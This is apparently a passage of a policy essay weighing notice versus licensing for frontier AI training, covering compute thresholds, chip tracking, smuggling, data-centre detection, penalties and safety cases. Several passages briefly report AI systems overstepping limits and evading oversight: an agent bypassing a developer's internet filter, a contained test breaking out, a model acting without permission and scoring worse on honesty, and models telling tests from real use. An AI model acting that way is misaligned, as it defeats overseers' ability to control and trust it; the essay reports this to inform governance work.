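The United States briefly had its own version under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and covered both planned training runs and those under way.

The American reports had to cover more than a European notice, including security and test results. Belfield, writing while the order was in force, adds that companies also had to report large data centres, which gave officials a second source of information. If a data centre's owner reports a cluster of 100,000 chips and no developer reports a training run there, officials can ask what the chips are for.

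Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president require companies to supply information for national defence, so he did not need a vote in Congress. President Trump did not need one either when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The Commerce Department had begun asking for reports only about a year earlier, so the episode offers little evidence on whether the reports made anyone safer. It does suggest that a reporting duty should rest on a statute to outlast a change of government. The order was also weak because it gave officials no power to halt a training run reported to them.

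### Listing models or regulating firms

A national registry would turn such reports into a standing list of large models. Guha and colleagues note that some proposals would add penalties for using an unregistered model. Customers would then help enforce the rule, because a hospital or bank would be foolish to buy a model that was illegal to use, and a developer that wanted their business would have to register it. A developer with no customers for its model, such as one that keeps it in-house, would not face this pressure.

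Guha and colleagues also expect practical problems. The criteria for registration may not match the danger, the office could receive a large number of entries, some developers would evade registration, and several agencies would have to co-ordinate. A registry also needs a rule for what counts as one model. The European rule treats a firm's later training of a model as part of the same model, which keeps the list short. But an entry made in January might describe a much weaker model than the one with the same name in December.

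Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating the firm. Their sample wording for a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what such a developer would then have to do, which could range from a simple duty to report to something as strict as a licence.

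Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training computation has become a worse guide to ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its results improve when it uses more computation after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than a single large model.

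Compute is also awkward to count. A firm might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^24 to generate artificial training data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so under a 10^25 threshold the firm has to file only if the law counts the compute used to generate the data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that might one day keep learning while in use. A legislature could answer each question, but different states might answer differently, and firms would have reason to plan their work around the rules.

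If the duty to declare depended on whether a system had dangerous abilities, a firm would have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring it under the law. This is also a good argument for limiting a first declaration to plain facts, such as computation, location and security.

A duty on the firm could cover risks that don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign state steals it. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has already shipped, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. The July break-in fits this view quite well, because the firm had failed to contain its test. Officials would have learned nothing about that failure from a notice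 that gave only the size of the original training run.

Their definition of research and development also includes any activity intended to develop such models, so it could cover spending on algorithmic research, which compute thresholds do not measure. Officials could use this spending to identify which firms to question, though it would not show which ideas a firm was pursuing.

However, the $1 billion line also has a gap. At $2 per chip-hour and 10^15 operations a second for each chip, $1 billion buys about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A firm that spent nearly all its money on one run could therefore train a model with 18 times the compute of the American thresholds without having to report. Spending on salaries and data would reduce that compute, but a well-funded newcomer could still train a frontier model unannounced. A law could require a firm to report if it either spent enough or planned a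 large enough run. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that mixtures are possible, including a model threshold that brings the whole firm under supervision.

### China's filing system

China's rules on generative AI, which Belfield lists beside the American and European ones, apply at a later stage than those do. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

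Our firm could complete its 10^27 run in China and use the model internally without making this filing. It would have to file when it wanted to open the service to the public. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, which makes the system closer to approval before release than to the European notice. China's system therefore gives the state more control over a launch than Article 52 does, but less warning of a training run.

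### Whether notice is too weak

People who want licences can point out that a warning has no value if nobody has the authority to act on it. Declaring a model doesn't make its weights harder to steal. The declared information may also be wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers complain that Europe's most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including those about computation, and to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market.

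Supporters of declaration can accept most of this, because a government can regulate a firm without making it wait for consent. It can demand a fuller notice that includes the firm's plans for security and for isolating its tests, and send inspectors to verify the notice. It can also set safety standards and punish firms that break them.

The government could even have an emergency power to stop work, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Declarations would help officials use this power because they would know where to look. The main remaining difference from a licence would be who has the burden of proof. A licence requires the firm to show that its run is safe enough, whereas under declaration with an emergency power, officials must show that the run is dangerous. Officials will often be unsure before training, and in that case the run could go ahead under declaration but not under a licence.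 Somebody who thinks a single run could cause an irreversible catastrophe has good reason to prefer a licence, while somebody who thinks most runs are safe and delay is harmful has good reason to prefer declaration.

### Whether notice leads to a licence

Opponents of regulation have the opposite worry, that a notice requirement will become a permit requirement. They have some reason to think so. Belfield presents notice as the first stage toward approval, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have officials report to Congress on licensing after a year of compulsory testing. A registry makes the change especially easy, because if using an unregistered model is illegal, an office can block a model just by not processing its form.

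Political pressure could have the same effect. If a disaster followed a training run that the government had known about for months, voters would ask why nobody had stopped it, and officials would have trouble defending a law that gave them no power to do so.

The record so far does not show that a duty to notify inevitably becomes a licensing requirement. The United States repealed its duty, and Europe's has not become a licence, though it has been in force only since August 2025. A statute requiring notification could also ban licensing, as Trump's order of June 2026 did. A later legislature could repeal the ban, but it could equally pass a licensing law where no duty to notify had ever existed.

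A more immediate danger is that officials might use the information in a notice to act under some other law. If Anthropic had been required to declare its next training run in June 2026, for instance, the Commerce Department would have known about that run while it was using export controls against two of the company's models. Lawmakers who want notice without permission would therefore have to limit how other agencies may use the filings, while still letting those agencies act in a real emergency.

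## Whether undeclared training can be found

Unless the authorities can find undeclared training runs, a firm that ignores a duty to declare its training, or to get a licence for it, gains an advantage over firms that comply. Supporters of either duty expect frontier runs to be hard to hide because they use so many chips and so much electricity.

### How large a run is

A leading AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. In training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it manages 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip then performs

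0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

The cluster draws about 45 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a similar figure per chip, about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of the chips and power, or 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. A run of 10^27 needs 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts. Scher and colleagues compare the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city.

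These figures depend on how long the developer is willing to wait. A year-long run needs about a quarter as many chips as a 90-day run, but people also have four times as long to notice it.

The footprint of training a model to a given level of ability also shrinks as algorithms improve. The table uses the assumption that the computation needed falls threefold each year, which is near the middle of published estimates. The last column also includes improvements in chips, which Scher and Thiergart put at about 1.6 times more computation per watt each year.

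| Years from now | Computation needed | Today's chips needed | Power with today's chips | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW | 9.4 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW | 2 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | 0.4 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 0.6 MW | 0.1 MW |

A model that takes a large industrial site to train today could therefore be trained in an ordinary-looking building in three or four years. The most capable models of that time would presumably still need enormous clusters, so an authority concerned only with those models could keep looking for large sites.

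### Following the chips

Few companies make the parts of an AI chip, so their sales records are a good place to start looking for undeclared training. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that an authority with these firms' co-operation could follow every new chip from the factory to a known data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

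Chips are harder to trace after they are sold. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for.

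A cluster of 32,000 chips is 0.16 per cent of the world's total, so a chip register would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of all chips before it could, by itself, rule out a single hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Missing chips may not all be in one place, and many are probably used for ordinary commercial work. The register would also show only who has the chips, not what they compute.

Regulators looking for undeclared training would have a fast-growing number of AI chips to monitor. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months.

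#### Chips smuggled to China

The best evidence on how chip controls fail comes from American export rules, which have barred sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power, and enough for 20 clusters that are each large enough for a 10^26 run.

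Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 in all, then adjusted for doubtful allegations and scaled the total up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on guesses about smuggling that investigators never saw. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable.

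Some of the trade in smuggled chips left traces in ordinary records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In another case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment through a company in Bangkok. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run the equipment. Nvidia disputes that a start-up's growth plan is a warning sign.

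Inspection after the sale did not work well either. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that these are often carried out by local salespeople, who have an incentive to make the sale. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. The United States has since begun to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to several Southeast Asian countries.

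A domestic licence should be easier to enforce than an export ban. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so a smuggler only has to get them there, whereas a firm that trains illegally in the United States stays within reach of American courts throughout the run. But hundreds of thousands of chips apparently got past the export rules, even though those rules cover expensive machines, some the size of a refrigerator, and most of the machines come from one company that officials were already watching.

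Epoch AI also points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can reveal many earlier shipments. Similarly, investigators who uncovered an undeclared training run after it ended could punish the developer, but the weights would already exist and somebody might have copied them.

#### Customers of cloud companies

A developer can also rent its chips. The rent for a training run of 10^26 FLOP is about $139 million if the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, and $56 million at full speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the lower speed. A cloud company normally knows who is paying a bill of that size, and it can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

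Know-your-customer rules, like those banks follow, would require companies that rent out chips to verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs. The rules would miss developers that own their chips and anyone who rents from a provider in a country without such rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a scheme of this kind to enforce its existing chip controls and learn how people get around them. Chinese customers can generally rent advanced chips outside China legally, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes those rentals.

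Customer checks get less attention than they deserve. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for enforcing an international agreement, and only two of the eight include customer checks.

### Looking for the building

If no record leads to a cluster, a government can search for the site. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites use cooling equipment that is common on other buildings.

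The next table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows how quickly the signs fade. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power, and uses their figure of one kilowatt per chip.

| Chips | Power | Largest run in 90 days | Visible cooling | Sites to search among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Distinctive | 335 to 1,325 data centres |
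| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 | Like a hospital or hotel | Up to 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 | Nothing distinctive | Millions of business premises |

Their claim that satellites are good at finding data centres larger than 10 megawatts rests on one analysis, by Joshua Clymer, of a program that detects data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than a program using public images can.

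A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 45 megawatts, far above Clymer's limit, so satellites could help enforce the American thresholds now. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs 4.5 megawatts, so satellites would be much less help with the European duty to notify or ControlAI's proposed training licence, unless the developer used a bigger cluster to finish sooner.

Public searches have so far covered only the largest sites. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses satellite images to follow the growth of very large data centres.

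Electricity records can also help find data centres, which use nearly the same amount of power around the clock, whereas offices use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use power steadily, and American officials have counted 137 large cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. A steady 10-megawatt load is therefore a reason to visit a site, but it proves little by itself. Twenty-five teams of inspectors, each visiting one site a week, could get around 1,325 data centres in about a year, but would need 23 years for 30,000. Scher and colleagues add that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

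Undeclared training is harder to find when somebody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Checking a data centre that officials know about

Once officials suspect a site, inspectors have to go inside. They can easily recognise server racks and cooling equipment, and they can count the chips and compare the total with the owner's declaration, much as nuclear inspectors check declared material. The visit does not show what the chips were computing the week before.

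*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, treats searching for hidden sites and monitoring known ones as separate jobs. Even at a known site, a firm could declare that a data centre runs finished models for customers and secretly use it to train a new one.

A power meter might reveal undeclared training. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together, exchange results and start again, usually about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. Serving customers does not produce this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data. It also raised a false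 alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods without training, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every site.

Watching a site for longer makes undeclared training much easier to detect. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers found, with false alarms for only 0.1 per cent of innocent sites. In small experiments, an operator using that disguise also needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation to get an equally good model.

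These results are promising for a cheap instrument that the operator does not control, but the power data were simulated. Nobody knows yet how well the method would work on a real data centre, where other machinery with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

Inspectors could also check a firm's declarations by comparing the computation its chips could have done with the computation in its records. Suppose that 32,000 chips draw full power for 90 days, enough for 10^26 FLOP, but the firm's records account for only 6 × 10^25. The missing 4 × 10^25 would be enough for four runs at the European threshold, so inspectors could ask the firm what it was used for. They could also rerun samples of the declared work on a computer they trust and compare the results with those the firm reported. Baker and colleagues describe checks of this kind, but they say more research is needed on records designed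 to fool a rerun.

If such checks leave doubts, an authority can order the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort. It is much easier to verify that a chip is idle than to verify what a busy one is doing.

#### Reports from the chips themselves

A chip with the right security features could keep a protected log of its work, which would give inspectors a clearer view than any other method. It could also help to prove its location. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposal in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response means the chip must be nearby. If thousands of chips stopped responding, officials would know something was wrong even if they did not know where the chips had gone.

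In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that new features of this kind could arrive quickly. Manufacturers would need several years to produce chips with these features in useful numbers, and older chips would remain in use. A rival state might also refuse to trust an American chip, because nobody can fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it.

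Their alternative is a separate device on the data centre's network, which engineers might be able to build and install after several months of focused work. The device turns the data that passes through it into a short digital fingerprint, which can be used to check the data later but doesn't reveal it. The firm later supplies the data itself to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Software there checks whether the data matches the fingerprint and whether the work followed the rules. It reports only the result, so the firm's code and weights stay secret.

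Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms. They also make the large assumption that governments want the system enough to pay for it and to let foreigners inspect their data centres. Some of the chip security features already exist, but Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that nobody had built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

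### People who might talk

A large cluster needs engineers, electricians, guards and accountants, and any of them may report it. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is

1 − 0.99^n

which is about 10 per cent for ten people, 63 per cent for a hundred and 95 per cent for three hundred. The 1 per cent is invented, and people who join a secret project together are unlikely to decide independently. Still, the sum shows why informers are a bigger threat to a company than to a handful of friends. It also works against the authorities as algorithms improve, because smaller clusters need fewer staff.

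Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared training without the target's consent by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages and breaking into networks. Harack and colleagues value this mainly as a check on whether another state's declarations are complete. They don't expect it to give a reliable, continuous view of the work inside a rival's data centres. An agency may also withhold its evidence to protect its source, and other governments would then have to take its word.

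### Training across many sites

Searches for large buildings would become less useful if developers could divide a frontier training run among many small ones. Developers have a legitimate reason to work on this, since getting enough electricity in one place is hard. According to Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, the largest published run using the main kind of distributed training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American ones.

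Rahman's simulation suggests that a run of 10^25 FLOP would also be feasible over ordinary internet connections, at about three times the cost of training in one place. It extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the cost could be quite different. Harack and colleagues assumed that such training would soon lose almost no efficiency, and concluded that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

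A chip register is better than satellites at detecting a training run split across sites, because the split run still needs at least as many chips and probably more. Rahman recommends combining a register with whistleblower programmes and inspections, and thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve little.

### When a penalty deters

An authority doesn't have to find every run if the punishment is severe enough. In the simplest model, a penalty deters a firm when

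chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose that a firm can launch three months ahead of its rivals by training without a licence, that the lead is worth $500 million, and that the chance of detection is 25 per cent. Epoch AI used 25 per cent as its central assumption for chip smuggling, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is a guess about a different offence.

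Now suppose that the law fines undeclared training at $1 million a day, the rate that the two older Senate bills would apply to other breaches. A 90-day run would cost the firm at most $90 million, and the expected fine is

0.25 × $90 million = $22.5 million

The firm expects to gain more than 20 times that much, so the fine would be too small even if the authorities caught every offender. At a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion, or about $22 million a day, to deter the firm. If the authorities also confiscated the model before the firm had earned anything from it, a penalty of $1.5 billion would be enough, because a firm that was caught would also lose its gain.

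Forced dissolution is a much greater threat. If the firm is worth $200 billion, its expected loss is

0.25 × $200 billion = $50 billion

or a hundred times the gain. The firm may doubt that a government would really close a company whose products hospitals and armed forces use. On these numbers, though, the threat works as long as the firm sees more than a 1 per cent chance that the government would carry it out after catching it.

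The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. A firm that expected $100 billion from a secret run would go ahead even if it was sure the government would dissolve it if it was caught. Some people in the industry expect the first superintelligence to be worth that much or more. Raising the chance of detection would help. Three independent methods that each catch a quarter of offenders would together catch 58 per cent, which would raise the expected loss to $116 billion. In practice, though, a site that escapes one search may well escape others too.

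The prison terms in some of the bills might still deter directors who would gamble with their shareholders' money.

### Firms, small groups and foreign states

A licensed firm that hides a project is the easiest of these offenders to catch. Officials know where its data centres are and can ask its suppliers how many chips it bought. It has many employees who could report the project, and its owners would lose a fortune if the firm were dissolved. But the firm is allowed to train some models, so a meter that detects training would go off every day for legitimate reasons. Inspectors would have to compare the firm's computation with its declarations and rely on employees to report what that comparison missed. Small experiments would be much harder to pick out than a complete frontier run, as they would be under a ban on research.

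An unlicensed group in the same country must buy or rent its chips from a supplier. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 chips, or about $139 million of cloud computing, and a site that is visible from space. Only a rich organisation could manage that, and its suppliers would have good reason to ask for a licence number. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, takes about 320 chips and half a megawatt. Satellites and electricity records would probably miss a cluster that small, so the police would depend on sales records and informers. Prison is more likely to deter such a group than dissolution, because its members would lose little if it were dissolved and could start another organisation.

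A foreign state is even harder to deal with, because another country's licensing law does not bind it and its own police can protect the project. It may hold smuggled chips that appear in no register. It can also supply its own power, and Scher and Thiergart think it might be able to generate a substantial amount covertly. With 100,000 chips, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, it could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, three times the American thresholds.

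Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a state that does not declare its training. Engadget relays a Bloomberg report that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. But regulators cannot fine or dissolve a government. Other states could threaten to cut off its chip supply or abandon their own restraint, and it would weigh those losses against a military advantage whose value nobody can estimate. The United States could enforce a licence at home without solving these problems, since its officials can inspect American data centres. But legislators who fear losing a race to China may want evidence about Chinese data centres before they vote for a licence.

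## Whether a regulator can judge a system before it is built

A regulator that could find every training run would still have to decide which ones to allow. Approval before training requires officials to judge a model that doesn't exist yet and so can't be tested. They have only the developer's plan, the record of its earlier models and any forecasts based on them.

### What a developer knows in advance

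A regulator can know much of the plan before a training run starts. The developer can say how many chips it will use, what data it will train on, who will have access to the weights and how it will keep the model off the internet. It can also say who will monitor the run and what would make them stop it. Officials can inspect the site and hire people to try to break in or out, without having to forecast what the model will be able to do.

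Forecasting abilities is much harder. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text, which is what it learns in the first stage of training, and extend the trend. One measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure means better predictions.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal pretraining metrics, which developers usually keep secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI code kept out of training. Below 0.80, OpenAI's models became much better at hacking and mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve open mathematical problems.

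If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47 per cent. The measure changed modestly between a fluent chatbot and a system that could solve open problems in mathematics.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and he adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A regulator is unlikely to make a better forecast than Pachocki, who has years of unpublished results to work from. The figures come from one company and one kind of text, so they are weak evidence about the exact levels at which abilities appear.

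### How well compute tracks risk

Most proposed licensing laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was more capable because OpenAI had got more out of the later stages of training, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A regulator ranking the two by compute alone would have given more attention to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

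Log-perplexity has one advantage over compute, because it falls when a developer finds better algorithms or data, even if the run stays the same size. That could matter soon, since The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports Pachocki's view that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

Log-perplexity also misses abilities that a model gains later. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists the weaknesses Pachocki admits, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Companies also use different test data, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

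Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logs total 900 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,200 scores 0.75, so a limit of 0.80 for both would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but a regulator would still need to check the figures. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI published.

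Risk also depends on what a model tends to do with its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on honesty tests and continued with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI therefore seems to think that this later training could produce a better-behaved model from the same base. An official who had judged GPT-6.1 Astra before it was built, from its size and its predecessor's record, would probably have approved it.

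### How drug regulators deal with the same problem

Officials who approve drug trials don't know whether the drug is safe either, but the American system lets them find out in steps. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue.

A company first tests a new molecule on animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an Investigational New Drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application describes the animal results, how the company makes the drug and how it will run the trial. The company may start the trial 30 days later unless the agency orders it to wait. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, mostly in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a large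 dossier, and the agency decides whether the company may sell the drug. Later, the agency can require more trials or withdraw the drug.

At the 30-day stage, officials are judging an experiment. They want to know whether the first doses are small enough and whether doctors will notice trouble in time. Regulators could ask similar questions about containment and monitoring before licensing a training run. An important difference is that when officials review a drug trial, the molecule already exists and has been given to animals.

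The closest AI equivalent of an animal test is a smaller training run. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Smaller runs are good for finding weaknesses in safeguards, but they cannot rule out an ability that appears only at full scale.

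#### Why AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly if applied simply. Carpenter has spent much of his career studying the FDA and isn't hostile to approval as such.

One problem is defining the product. A drug sold in a pharmacy is the same molecule that patients took in the trial, but an AI model may change after its release. And if one company trains the model, another adapts it, and a third connects it to a bank's computers, tests at the first company may provide little information about the system the bank ends up using.

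A harder problem is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people cannot put odds on the outcomes and may not even be able to list them. Drug regulators usually know where to look. The liver breaks down many medicines, for instance, so they have well-developed ways to measure liver damage. They also have enough patients to use statistics. If none of n patients suffers a given harm, its true rate is probably (with 95 per cent confidence) below about

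3 ÷ n

so 3,000 patients without a case suggest a rate below one in 1,000.

A developer can run a test 3,000 times too, but the same calculation is less reassuring. If customers used the model a million times a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also covers only the harm that testers thought to look for, and it assumes that the test resembles real use, although some models can distinguish tests from real use.

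Harm from AI may also spread from one system or person to many others, while a bad reaction to a drug usually affects only the patient.

Parts of the comparison with drug approval work. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may depend on an industry having few firms, so that officials can identify them and see what they are testing. That describes frontier AI quite well for now. They also observe that drug companies behave well with the regulator because they will soon need its approval for another product. AI developers, which release models every few months, would have the same incentive. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval outright, and expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to help with some of the difficulties.

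#### An approval process in steps

*Certified Safe* (2024) is the most developed proposed design, and it borrows mainly from the American process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization. The developer would give the regulator a timetable, details of the model and estimates of how its capabilities would develop during training. Officials would also verify the agreed safety and security measures.

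While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and officials would check the results. A model that passed would get a card stating how the developer may deploy it and what safeguards must stay in place.

This lets officials put off some of the decisions they are least able to make beforehand. If a half-trained model is unexpectedly good at chemistry, they can add a requirement about chemistry. The developer's estimates are useful even if they are wrong, because a model far ahead of its forecast at the halfway point gives officials a reason to distrust the forecast for the second half.

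Officials would have to test a model often during training. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, cites research in which the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. In the 116-day run of 10^27 FLOP described earlier, the last fivefold increase lasts from day 23 to the end, so an official who tested only at those two points could miss the whole change. Even testing at every doubling of compute could leave a gap of 58 days, so weekly tests would make more sense late in a run.

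*Certified Safe* describes several remaining problems. A developer might use a model internally without permission, and a compute threshold might cover many harmless models. The regulator would also need a complete and specific list of requirements and reliable experiments for each. The design lets officials judge a system at a better time, but they would still need tests for harms that nobody has yet identified.

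### A safety case for a training run

A developer could give officials a safety case, which sets out its reasons for thinking a training run is safe. Belfield's plan might also require one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to industries where failures can kill, and treat them as a way to justify deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to decisions about development, including training.

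OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent bypassed the company's internet filter. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

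The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By that stage, a base model already exists and the company can test it. The proposal is therefore less useful for deciding whether to start the first stage of training, when there is no model to test.

The documents would cover three technical subjects:

- **Alignment training.** Reviewers check the training data and the software that grades the model, so that training doesn't reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests.
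- **Containment.** Engineers isolate the run and use partly trained versions of the model to look for ways out. They keep records of what the agents did in storage that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Software raises an alert when an agent misbehaves, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

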